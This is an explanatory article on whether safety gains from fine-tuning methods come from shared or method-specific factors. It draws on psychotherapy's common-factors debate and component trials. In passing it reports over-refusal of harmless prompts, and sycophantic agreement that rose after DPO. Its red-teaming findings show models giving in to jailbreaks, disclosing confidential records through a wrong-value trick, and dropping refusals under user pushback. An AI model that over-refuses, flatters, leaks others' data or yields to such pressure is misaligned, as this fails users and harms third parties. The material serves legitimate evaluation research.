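# Are the safety gains of fine-tuning due to specific techniques or to factors they share?

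## What are the main safety fine-tuning methods, and how is a safety gain measured?

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, when a developer trains a network to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The result, a base model, writes fluently, but its training objective doesn't distinguish requests it should answer from requests it should refuse. Developers then train it further on far smaller sets of examples. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training meant to stop the model from helping with harm. Its forms include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, and training on written principles. Models trained with any of these methods tend to refuse more harmful requests than they did before. It is much less clear whether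 this improvement comes from what is particular to each method or from what the methods share. Psychotherapy researchers have debated the same question about their treatments since 1936.

### One harmful request, several kinds of training example

Suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick their grandmother into giving up her bank password. A base model may write the message, or it may continue with more requests like it, because such requests often appear in lists on the web.

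SFT trains the model to imitate a good answer. The training example is the request *x* together with one answer *y*, say a short refusal with an offer to explain how banks let relatives help with an account. The developer minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer, given the request and the answer so far. Lowering the loss makes the example answer more probable. Nothing in the example shows a bad answer.

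Preference methods turn the training example into a triple of the same request, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the refusal) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the scam message). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual order as SFT followed by either RLHF or DPO.

In RLHF the developer first fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

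$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the refusal scores 2 and the scam message 0, the formula puts the chance that the rater prefers the refusal at 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model itself to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

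The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT checkpoint. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. At this stage the training example is only the request. The model writes its own answer about the grandmother (on-policy data), the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the probabilities in small, bounded steps. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that false refusals rose steeply once the divergence went above 6, and they tuned the penalty to keep it lower.

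DPO, which its inventors derived from the RLHF objective, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The term $g_\theta(y)$ is the difference between the answer's log probability in the model being trained and in the reference model. The loss falls when the refusal's probability, relative to the reference model, rises faster than the scam message's. ORPO, a relative of DPO, adds a term to the SFT loss that favours higher odds for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. It uses no reference model. KTO, another relative, learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

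Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model instead of people to produce the examples. In the first stage, the model answers the grandmother request, perhaps badly. The developer then prompts it to criticise its answer against a written principle, such as not helping anyone deceive another person, and to rewrite the answer. The developer runs SFT on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each request, and a model prompted with a principle picks the better one. These picks replace human preferences in fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about their training, finds that developers increasingly rely on such model-written data.

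### The stages pile up

Developers usually apply several of these methods in sequence. Apertus, a family of fully open models from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, is a useful example because its developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages for the model with 8 billion parameters (8B). The first is SFT. The second is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. The third is an online form of DPO, which samples fresh answers from the model and has a judge model pick the best and the worst. The fourth derives from constitutional training. A judge model reads the project's published charter and writes feedback on an answer, and the developers then train the model to answer as it would have with that feedback in its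 prompt.

The table shows the 8B model's results at each stage. The columns for ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements about minorities) and BBQ (avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions) give accuracies from Xu and colleagues, so higher is better. The last column comes from outside testing in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026). It shows how often the model disclosed another person's confidential record when a user quoted a wrong value and asked for a correction, so lower is better.

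| Stage added | Training material | ToxiGen | BBQ | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.7 million text conversations, about 16,000 of them safety refusals | 53.8 | 62.9 | 71% |
| Verifiable rewards | 349,300 prompts in maths, code, instructions and puzzles | 73.3 | 67.4 | 82% |
| Online DPO | About 243,000 prompts, some on safety | 81.9 | 67.8 | 97% |
| Charter alignment | 8,354 safety prompts | 81.7 | 67.6 | 96% |

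Someone with only the released model would see only the bottom row. Even with the full table, it is hard to tell what caused each change. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the change in safety to preference alignment, and this holds for BBQ in the larger 70B model, where the score rose 12.4 points at the DPO stage. But the largest gain in the table, 19.5 points on ToxiGen, came from reinforcement learning on a mixture with no safety dataset. That gain may reflect better multiple-choice answering more than better safety. The disclosure rate also got worse at the stages where the two benchmarks improved. Yet in the 70B model, DPO cut disclosure on plain, undisguised requests from 32% to 4%, so the same training can help on one measure and do little on a closely related one.

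Comparing adjacent rows also doesn't isolate a stage's own contribution, because its effect depends on the stages before it. Xu and colleagues tested this for instruction following, though not for safety. Online DPO straight after SFT raised the 8B model's score on the IFEval benchmark from 80.2 to 86.1, a gain of 5.9 points. After reinforcement learning had already raised the score to 85.8, the same kind of training added only 3.8 points.

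Other developers order their stages differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts DPO before reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus puts it after, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages ending with RLHF. Most developers do not release the intermediate models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside six open models, could follow the process stage by stage in only three of them.

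### What counts as safer

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. It depends heavily on how the tester words the requests, and direct requests are a fairly easy test. The finished Apertus 8B fulfilled 1.3% of the direct requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and 31.5% of those that people had disguised with jailbreaks.

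A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little unless over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is also measured. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that merely look dangerous, the Apertus 8B model refused 3.6% after SFT and 81.5% by the end of training. Most of the increase appeared at the DPO stage, where the judge scored answers only for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates. Some researchers now plot the two measures against each other. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) plots resistance to two automated attacks against compliance with three sets of mostly harmless prompts.

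Safety can be tested on prompts like those in the training data (in distribution) or unlike them (out of distribution), and the results can differ widely. Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, with several methods and counted how often each version gave unsafe help. The ORPO version did so on 7.4% of prompts from the same source as its training data and on 50.1% of prompts from DataAdvisor, a dataset not used in its training. Janiak and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of test is blurry, because safety datasets all try to cover the same harms. BeaverTails, one of their two out-of-distribution datasets, also comes from the same research group as the training set.

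Researchers use a model judge, a language model with instructions for grading, rather than reading all these answers by hand. Janiak and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on a sample of 1,920 question-answer pairs covering all their criteria, and on safety the two agreed 98.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a gap of forty points, but it may not be for a gap of two points, particularly if the judge errs more often on one method's style of refusal than on another's.

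Single-prompt tests also miss what happens when a user pushes back on a refusal. In a multi-turn audit, a person or another model challenges refusals and offers reassurances to see when the tested model gives in. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that gives models the same tasks in chat and in control of a simulated robot, found that pushback overturned refusals about twice as often in the simulator as in chat. Safety training that works on the first turn of a chat may therefore work less well in later turns or other settings.

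All of these measures give levels. A safety gain is a difference between two levels, and it has no value until someone names the comparator. For a measure *m* on which lower is better, the gain of method *A* over comparator *C* is

$$G(A, C) = m(C) - m(A)$$

Janiak and colleagues' DPO model gave unsafe help on 2.6% of the DataAdvisor prompts, and their SFT model did so on 91.4%, so DPO's gain over SFT is 88.8 points. Its gain over ORPO is 47.5 points, and it did 2.2 points worse than PPO, which failed on only 0.4% of prompts. The gain over SFT is the largest but least informative, because the researchers trained the SFT model on general instructions only and gave safety examples to every other method. That gain therefore combines the effect of DPO with the effect of having any safety examples at all.

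### Common factors, specific factors and three different claims

A common factor is an ingredient that all the compared methods share, and that could therefore explain a gain they all show. A specific factor is an ingredient that only one or some of the methods have, and that someone says causes part of the gain. The question is how much of a specified safety gain, over a specified comparator, comes from each kind of factor.

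Whether an ingredient counts as specific or shared depends on which methods are compared. PPO and DPO share a pull towards a reference model, but this ingredient becomes specific if the comparison includes ORPO, which has no reference model. Data can also be either specific or shared. In the Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, the CoCoNot safety dataset supplies 10,957 examples to SFT and 2,203 to DPO. In the older OLMo 2 recipe, no source of preference pairs is labelled as safety data, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT. Comparing SFT with DPO in such a pipeline therefore partly compares a first round of training on safety prompts with a second.

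Readers can also infer little about the training data from a method's name. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users when it should not. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, but DPO on one part of the preference data produced less of this agreement than DPO on another part with the same loss function.

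If two methods reach the same attack success rate, the test supports only the claim that their results are equal, meaning that their scores differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, on the measure and prompts tested. It doesn't establish that the methods work in the same way or that the same ingredient produced both gains. For example, when applied after SFT, online DPO and reinforcement learning gave the 8B Apertus model instruction-following scores within 0.3 points of each other, although one method took its training signal from a judge's opinion and the other from a program that checked the answer. Using both methods gave a higher score than using either alone, which is some evidence that their effects were not quite the same.

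Equal internal changes means that training altered the same features or circuits. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of this. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of Pythia-1B, a small research model, that differed in the last stretch of their pretraining data. After SFT, they matched closely on refusal, general capability and instruction following. When both then went through the same DPO recipe, the version whose pretraining had ended on safety material lost less of its refusal behaviour. The two versions had therefore differed in some relevant way that the tests after SFT did not detect.

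If common factors account for most of the safety gain, it makes sense for a developer to choose the working method that needs the fewest resources and put the rest into better safety examples, a better base model and wider testing. If specific factors account for it, choosing that method makes the model less safe. The methods can differ greatly in the resources they need. Online DPO on the 70B Apertus model occupied 144 nodes of a supercomputer, including 16 just to run the judge, whereas ordinary DPO can work from a fixed file of answers. Chalkidis argues that choices about values and data shape alignment far more than the details of the optimisation algorithm do. This is plausible, but the argument rests on companies' documentation, which can't show what would have happened under a different algorithm.

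Xu and colleagues left the charter alignment stage out of the released 70B model because they wrongly blamed it for damaging the model's mathematical ability in early runs. After the release, they traced the damage to a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two stages. Once they fixed the mismatch, the method trained stably and brought a modest gain of 2.4% in agreement with the charter.

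## What did psychotherapy research find when it asked the same question?

Psychotherapists have long worked from theories that contradict one another. A psychoanalyst looks for conflicts the patient is unaware of, a cognitive therapist tries to correct false or overly bleak beliefs, and a behaviour therapist works on the patient's everyday behaviour. Patients tend to improve by similar amounts in all of these treatments. Researchers have long argued over why, and in doing so they developed the dismantling and additive designs, which also suit the stages of a model's training. They also learned how easily the results can mislead.

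### The dodo bird verdict

The argument began when Rosenzweig (1936), in *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, observed that every school of therapy could point to cures and took them as evidence for its own theory. Since the theories conflict, the cures can't confirm them all. He suspected that therapies might work through factors other than those their theories describe, and that these factors might overlap far more than the theories do. Psychoanalysis, for instance, might help because the patient unlearns poor social habits in the analyst's company, which would support Pavlov's ideas better than Freud's.

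Rosenzweig's paper opens with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the Dodo declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Later researchers called the claim that all established therapies work equally well the "dodo bird verdict". Rosenzweig himself assumed equal success only to simplify his argument. He called the assumption "not well-founded" because some treatments very likely suit some cases better than others. In a footnote, he added that a more pressing problem was why all methods fail in so many cases.

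Systematic comparisons followed about forty years later. Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky (1975) tallied the controlled trials that had compared one therapy with another. Most patients had benefited, and most trials found no significant difference between therapies in the proportion who improved. Such a tally leaves out the size of the differences, and it counts a trial too small to detect a difference as a tie.

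Smith and Glass (1977) averaged results instead of counting them. They converted the findings of 375 studies into standardised differences (*d*), the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average therapy patient was 0.68 standard deviations better off than the average untreated person, and so did better than about 75% of untreated people. Behavioural therapies at first seemed to be about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the rest. When Smith and Glass kept only the experiments that tested both kinds of therapy against the same control group, the lead shrank to 0.07.

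Wampold and colleagues (1997) looked only at trials comparing two bona fide therapies, meaning treatments that their providers intended to work, and found 277 such comparisons. Neither therapy is naturally the control, so the sign of each difference is arbitrary, and an average near zero doesn't show that the therapies work equally well. The researchers therefore examined how widely the differences were spread. If some therapies were better than others, the differences should vary around zero more than chance alone would explain, but they didn't. Even on the assumptions most favourable to a difference, the true gap between therapies was an effect size of about 0.20 at most.

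More recent data are consistent with this, at least for depression. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues of 409 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), with 52,702 patients. 42% of patients responded to CBT, compared with 19% in control conditions such as usual care and waiting lists. CBT's advantage over other psychotherapies was very small, and it was no longer significant when the researchers varied the assumptions of the analysis.

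### What the therapies might have in common

Rosenzweig proposed several explanations for why different therapies succeed equally. All therapies allow processes that no one puts into words, such as the relief of expressing strong feelings. All schools have some therapists with the right personality. Any consistent doctrine, whether true or not, gives a confused patient a way to make sense of their troubles. Finally, he argued that the parts of a personality depend on each other so closely that a change at any important point spreads to the rest. This last explanation requires no shared ingredient, because two therapies could start at different points, use different means and still arrive at the same result. The paper that founded the study of common factors therefore included a way for specific factors to produce equal outcomes.

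Later authors made the list much longer. In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank emphasised the expectation of help, the relationship with the healer, an explanation of the symptoms and a ritual that both people take part in. By 1990 Grencavage and Norcross had collected 89 proposed common factors from 50 publications. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) singles out a genuine relationship between therapist and patient, hope, and a convincing rationale for the treatment.

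Supporters of common factors often estimate the size of their effects. Laska and colleagues (2014) attributed 11.5% of the variation in outcomes to agreement and collaboration on goals, 9% to empathy, 7.5% to the alliance between therapist and patient, and less than 1% to the choice of treatment. The figure for treatments comes from trials that assigned patients to them at random, but the figure for the alliance comes from correlations, and patients who are already recovering may like their therapists more as a result. Common factors have had few experimental tests because it is hard to assign patients at random to an empathic or an unempathic therapist. Watkins and Newbold cite a review that found no conclusive evidence that either common or specific factors explain how psychotherapy works.

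### Taking a therapy apart

A trial of one whole therapy against another can't show which parts of either one matter. Component studies vary one part at a time. A dismantling study compares the full treatment with the same treatment minus a component, and an additive study compares an existing treatment with the same treatment plus a component. If *Y* is the average improvement and a full treatment has the components *A*, *B* and *C*, a dismantling study that removes *C* estimates

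$$\Delta_C = Y(A,B,C) - Y(A,B)$$

An additive study, which starts from *A* and *B* and adds *C*, also estimates the effect of *C* when *A* and *B* are already there.

The best-known example is a trial of cognitive therapy for depression by Jacobson and colleagues (1996). In the theory behind the treatment, depression persists because people hold distorted beliefs about themselves and the world, so changing those beliefs should be essential. The full therapy has three layers:

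- Behavioural activation: the patient plans and carries out activities likely to bring pleasure or a sense of achievement.
- Work on automatic thoughts: the patient learns to notice and test the negative thoughts that come up during the day.
- Work on core schemas: the therapist addresses deeper, lasting beliefs, such as a conviction of being unlovable.

The researchers randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to three groups of about 50. One group received behavioural activation alone, one received activation plus work on automatic thoughts, and one received the full therapy. Four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three treatments, so differences between therapists could not explain a difference between groups.

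The full therapy did no better than either reduced version, at the end of treatment or six months later. *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* (Gortner, Gollan and colleagues, 1998) followed 137 of the participants for two years and found that activation alone prevented relapse as well as the full therapy did. The therapists had favoured the full therapy, so their preferences are unlikely to explain the result. Activation also changed negative thinking as much as the full therapy did. A behavioural component may therefore work by changing beliefs, so finding out which component helps doesn't establish how it helps.

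Every patient in the trial received activation, so the trial can't establish that activation is the active ingredient of cognitive therapy, although many readers concluded that it is. As Watkins and Newbold point out, the trial measured what the cognitive components add to activation, but could not measure the effect of activation compared with no activation. Three components that can each be present or absent make eight possible treatments, and Jacobson and colleagues tested three of them. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, also disputes that the results make activation the essential component. One of his arguments is that patients improve most in the early weeks of therapy, so whichever component comes first will tend to get the credit, and one that would have come later will look unnecessary.

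Dismantling studies sometimes find differences. *Existing and Potential Therapies for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Persistent Post-Concussion Symptoms*, a review, describes a trial by Resick and colleagues (2008) with 150 participants that compared a full trauma therapy with its cognitive part alone and its writing part alone. Every group improved, but the cognitive part did better than the writing part.

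### Small trials and pooled results

Most component studies are too small for the differences they look for. For a trial with two equal arms, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 patients per arm. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) covered 66 component studies with 3,244 participants and found an average of 23 patients per arm. A trial of that size has 80% power only if the true difference is at least 0.84. If the true difference is 0.2, it will reach significance about one time in ten. Even the trial by Jacobson and colleagues, with 50 patients per arm, had 80% power only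 for differences above about 0.56.

A difference of 0.84 would be unusually large for a single component. Bell and colleagues cite an average difference of 0.48 between an entire active treatment and a placebo, and a component study removes only part of a treatment. To detect half that effect, 0.24, a trial needs more than 250 patients per arm. We should therefore expect mostly null results from trials with 23 patients per arm, whether or not the components work.

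Pooling many trials helps, and the table lists the main attempts to do so. Positive numbers mean the treatment with more components did better. The figures from Bell and colleagues cover only outcomes on the problem the therapy targeted.

| Studies pooled | Design | Measured | Number | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold (2001) | Both together | End of treatment | 27 comparisons | −0.20 (not significant) |
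| Bell and colleagues | Dismantling | End of treatment | 30 studies | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Bell and colleagues | Dismantling | Follow-up | 19 studies | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Bell and colleagues | Additive | End of treatment | 34 studies | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Bell and colleagues | Additive | Follow-up | 32 studies | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |
| Adult depression only, published 2019 | Both together | End of treatment | 22 comparisons | 0.21 (0.03 to 0.39) |

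Ahn and Wampold took their studies from four journals of the 1990s. They concluded that component studies gave no evidence that specific ingredients help, since treatments without the component did, if anything, slightly better than those with it. Bell and colleagues found more than three times as many studies and separated those that removed a component from those that added one. Removing a component made almost no difference on average, while adding one helped a little. By their conversion, an effect size of 0.24 at follow-up means that 56% of patients with the extra component do better than the median patient, compared with 44% of those without it.

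The two designs address the same question, yet their results differ. Bell and colleagues suggest that researchers choose different components to test. People who add a component usually believe in it, whereas people who remove one often suspect that it does nothing. Ten of the dismantling studies removed the eye movements from eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a trauma treatment, and many of those seem to have been designed to debunk them. The EMDR studies can't be the whole explanation, because the other twenty dismantling studies also averaged 0.01. Extra hours of therapy don't explain the additive result either, because studies that kept the number of sessions equal found the same difference at the end of treatment as studies that added sessions.

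The larger figure at follow-up is less certain, because Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold (2015) could not reproduce the long-term benefit when they reanalysed the data with methods designed for repeated measurements.

The depression trials in the bottom row illustrate the shortage of evidence. The 22 comparisons come from 16 studies with 1,146 patients, or 26 per arm on average. One trial could detect a difference of 0.27, but none of the others could detect one below 0.55. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias. Three small studies that removed behavioural activation from CBT found a loss of 0.46, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.91. Removing everything except activation led to a loss of only 0.06. These results fit the popular interpretation of the trial by Jacobson and colleagues, but the evidence for activation comes from just those three studies, which have a considerable risk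 of bias.

### Disputes over the verdict

Critics of the dodo bird verdict often begin by pointing out that finding no significant difference between two treatments doesn't show they are equivalent. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. One estimate puts the smallest clinically relevant difference in depression at 0.24 standard deviations. A trial with 23 patients per arm has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 standard deviations on either side of its result, so it can't rule out a difference that small.

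Defenders of the verdict can point to the pooled data. The interval for the dismantling studies, −0.11 to 0.12, lies well inside that margin, so removing a component makes little difference on average across the problems and components that researchers happened to choose. This reply is weaker for depression alone, where the dismantling studies gave a pooled difference of 0.26, which was not significant but is slightly larger than the margin.

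Averages can hide real differences. If a few components matter and most do not, the pooled effect will be near zero. Pooling across disorders can likewise hide a difference that exists for only some of them. Crits-Christoph (1997) objected that 79 of the 114 studies in the meta-analysis by Wampold and colleagues compared similar treatments, which made small differences likely from the start. Siev and Chambless (2007) separated two anxiety disorders and found that cognitive therapy did better than relaxation for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety. Wampold and colleagues replied that the panic result lost significance without one trial, which had an unusually large difference of 1.02. Their reply weakens this example but doesn't show that therapies are equally effective for panic disorder.

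Averaging across outcomes or levels of severity can hide differences between therapies in the same way. Bell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tolin (2010) in which CBT's lead over other therapies appeared larger on patients' main symptoms than on measures such as self-concept. A study that averages both kinds of measure will report a smaller lead than one that looks only at main symptoms. For severity, a trial later than the one by Jacobson and colleagues had suggested that behavioural activation is better than cognitive therapy for severely depressed patients, but nobody had replicated that finding. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) therefore reanalysed the Jacobson trial for severe depression in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*.

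Trials that use a waiting list as the control group can overstate the benefit of therapy. People on the list know that help is coming and may put off other efforts to get better, so the comparison counts the harm of waiting as a benefit of therapy. *The process and delivery of CBT for depression in adults*, which combined 91 studies, found that people on waiting lists did worse than people in usual care. This doesn't affect head-to-head trials between therapies, so the verdict still holds. But the total benefit to be divided between common and specific factors is smaller than it appears in many trials.

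A placebo therapy is meant to supply attention and hope without the active technique, but a suitable one is hard to design. Watkins and Newbold cite a meta-analysis in which real therapies did better than placebos that had fewer sessions or less well-trained therapists, but hardly better than placebos with a matching structure. Supporters of common factors regard this as strong evidence for their view. But the better a placebo matches a therapy in training, time and credibility, the more it becomes a real treatment with ingredients of its own. If the placebo is weak, a real therapy's advantage may come from common factors that the placebo lacked.

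Researchers' preferences also predict results. Luborsky and colleagues (1999) rated researchers' allegiance to the treatments being compared in 29 studies, using the researchers' own statements, their colleagues' judgments and their earlier writings. Together these ratings accounted for about two thirds of the variation in which treatment did better. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a much weaker correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. Its strength also depended on whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias.

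Allegiance can affect a trial without any dishonesty. Researchers may have experienced specialists deliver their own therapy but train the rival therapists in a short workshop. They may also favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked, in which case the correlation between allegiance and results partly reflects good judgment. It is hard to tell whether allegiance affected the depression trial large enough to detect a difference of 0.27. In that trial, Berking and colleagues (2013) found that training in emotion regulation improved the results of CBT, and Berking had written the training manual. The evidence is fairly strong for a component study, but an independent team should repeat the trial.

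Even perfectly equal outcomes between therapies would not establish what caused them, as Watkins and Newbold point out and as Rosenzweig's idea about personality already implied. A null result in a component study is even weaker evidence about common factors. As Bell and colleagues note, both arms of such a study still contain specific components, and no group receives the common factors alone. The study can therefore show that one component is unnecessary when the others are present, but not that the common factors produced the improvement.

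### Component networks and factorial trials

Two newer methods try to estimate many components at once. Component network meta-analysis takes existing trials and describes each treatment as a bundle of parts. In its simplest form it assumes that the effect of a treatment *T* is the sum of the effects of its components:

$$\delta_T = \sum_{c \in T} \beta_c$$

A trial comparing activation plus cognitive work with activation alone helps estimate the effect of the cognitive work, and a trial comparing activation with usual care helps estimate the effect of activation. The model fits the values of $\beta_c$ to all the trials together, so it can use studies that weren't designed as component studies.

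The results so far conflict. *The process and delivery of CBT for depression in adults* found no evidence for a specific effect of any content component, whereas a network analysis of internet-delivered CBT ranked behavioural activation as the most effective skill. The trials in a network analysis differ in their patients and measures, and components with the same name may differ between trials. The assumption that the components' effects add up is also hard to check. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* found no interactions between components, but its data were sparse, so it had little power to detect them.

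A factorial trial avoids mixing studies by randomly assigning each component within a single experiment. Each participant counts towards the estimate for every component, either as someone who received it or as someone who did not. Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022), in *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, tested five skills this way: self-monitoring, behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, assertiveness training and problem solving. The students had symptoms too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. An app gave each student one of the 32 possible combinations, from no skills to all five. Each estimate therefore compared two groups of about 546 students, more than enough to detect a difference of 0.2.

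None of the five skills made a significant difference to depression after eight weeks. The estimates ranged from a benefit of 0.04 for activation to a disadvantage of 0.06 for assertiveness training, and the intervals excluded any benefit above 0.16. The students improved whatever they received, which fits a common-factors explanation. But the trial had no untreated group, and the students had entered with raised depression scores, which tend to fall by themselves, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the app.

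A team that included some of the same researchers reached a different answer in the RESiLIENT trial. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 3,936 Japanese adults to twelve groups of about 328. Five groups each learned one skill: activation, cognitive restructuring, problem solving, assertion training or behaviour therapy for insomnia. Four learned activation plus one of the other skills. The other three were control groups, who waited six weeks for treatment, read general health information or filled in a weekly depression questionnaire. The researchers combined the groups into four small factorial trials. All five skills reduced depression at six weeks, by 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) for activation and by 0.24 to 0.27 for each of the others.

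Those figures average over two quite different situations, which the table separates for activation and problem solving. Positive numbers mean a larger fall in depression. The figure of 0.29 follows from the others by subtraction.

| Skills taught | Advantage over waiting | Advantage over weekly questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Behavioural activation | 0.65 | 0.29 |
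| Both | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Problem solving had an advantage of 0.52 over waiting when used by itself, but contributed 0.02 when added to activation. The factorial estimate of 0.27 is the average of these two numbers and describes neither case. Researchers who tested problem solving against a waiting list would have concluded that it was effective, and those who removed it from the two-skill programme in a dismantling study would have concluded that it was useless, even though both groups would have measured their own comparison correctly.

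Part of the reason is that with any first skill, the participant also stops waiting, starts using an app and has some reason to expect improvement. A second skill can't add these changes again. Furukawa and colleagues estimated their effects separately. At six weeks, nonspecific effects of treatment improved outcomes by 0.18 (0.04 to 0.32), and being on the waiting list worsened them by 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31). Together, these effects account for just over half of activation's advantage over waiting and about two thirds of problem solving's.

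Few experiments have come this close to dividing a therapy's benefit between common and specific factors, but the division is still rough. Participants had no convincing reason to expect a weekly questionnaire to help them, so some of the advantage over it may come from expectation rather than the skill. They also knew what they were receiving and rated their own symptoms. The app had no therapist, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the alliance between therapist and patient, the common factor that researchers have discussed most.

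The interactions in RESiLIENT may also explain much of the null result in the student trial. Each of the five skills was assigned to half the students, so the average student had two of the other four, and only one in sixteen had none of them. Sakata and colleagues therefore mostly measured how much a skill adds to other skills, and RESiLIENT also found that it adds little at six weeks. The students also had only a week for each skill, and 61% of those assigned all five completed the last one.

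Whether a trial detects an effect specific to one technique also depends on the outcome it measures. All five skills reduced depression, but on a measure of insomnia only the two programmes that included the sleep therapy did better than general health information, by 0.33 for the sleep therapy alone and 0.27 for the sleep therapy combined with activation. *Personalised & optimised therapy (POT) algorithm using five cognitive and behavioural skills* (2025) uses data from 4,469 of the trial's participants to match skills to individuals, because the best skill on average may not be the best one for each person.

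By week 26 the nonspecific benefit had disappeared, while the effects of the individual skills had tended to grow. Programmes with two skills now had a small advantage of 0.08 over programmes with one, although participants had hardly opened the app for months.

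## What do the methods share by construction, and what does each add?

A component study needs a list of components, which the RESiLIENT researchers had because they had defined five skills and knew who learned each one. Much less can be inferred about a safety training method's components from its name, so the table below shows which of eight components each of six methods uses in its standard form.

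| Ingredient | SFT | RLHF with PPO | DPO | ORPO | KTO | Constitutional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety prompts | If included | If included | If included | If included | If included | Yes |
| Source of target answers | People or another model | The model itself | Fixed file of pairs | Fixed file of pairs | Fixed file of labelled answers | The model's revisions, then its own samples |
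| Contrast with rejected answers | No | Through the reward model | In pairs | In pairs | One answer at a time | Second stage only |
| On-policy data | No | Yes | No | No | No | Second stage |
| Closeness to the reference model | Only through short training | KL penalty | Reference model in the loss | Only through short training | Reference model in the loss | KL penalty in second stage |
| Written principles | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes |
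| Written reasoning | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Critiques, when making the data |

In any fair comparison of these methods, the common factors are the pretrained base, the safety prompts and a supply of acceptable answers, although the answers come from different sources. Training on the contrast between acceptable and rejected answers is a specific factor when a study compares SFT with DPO, but a common factor when it compares DPO with RLHF. Only RLHF and constitutional training use on-policy data, and only constitutional training requires written principles. Developers can put written reasoning before the answers in any of the methods, so it isn't specific to one.

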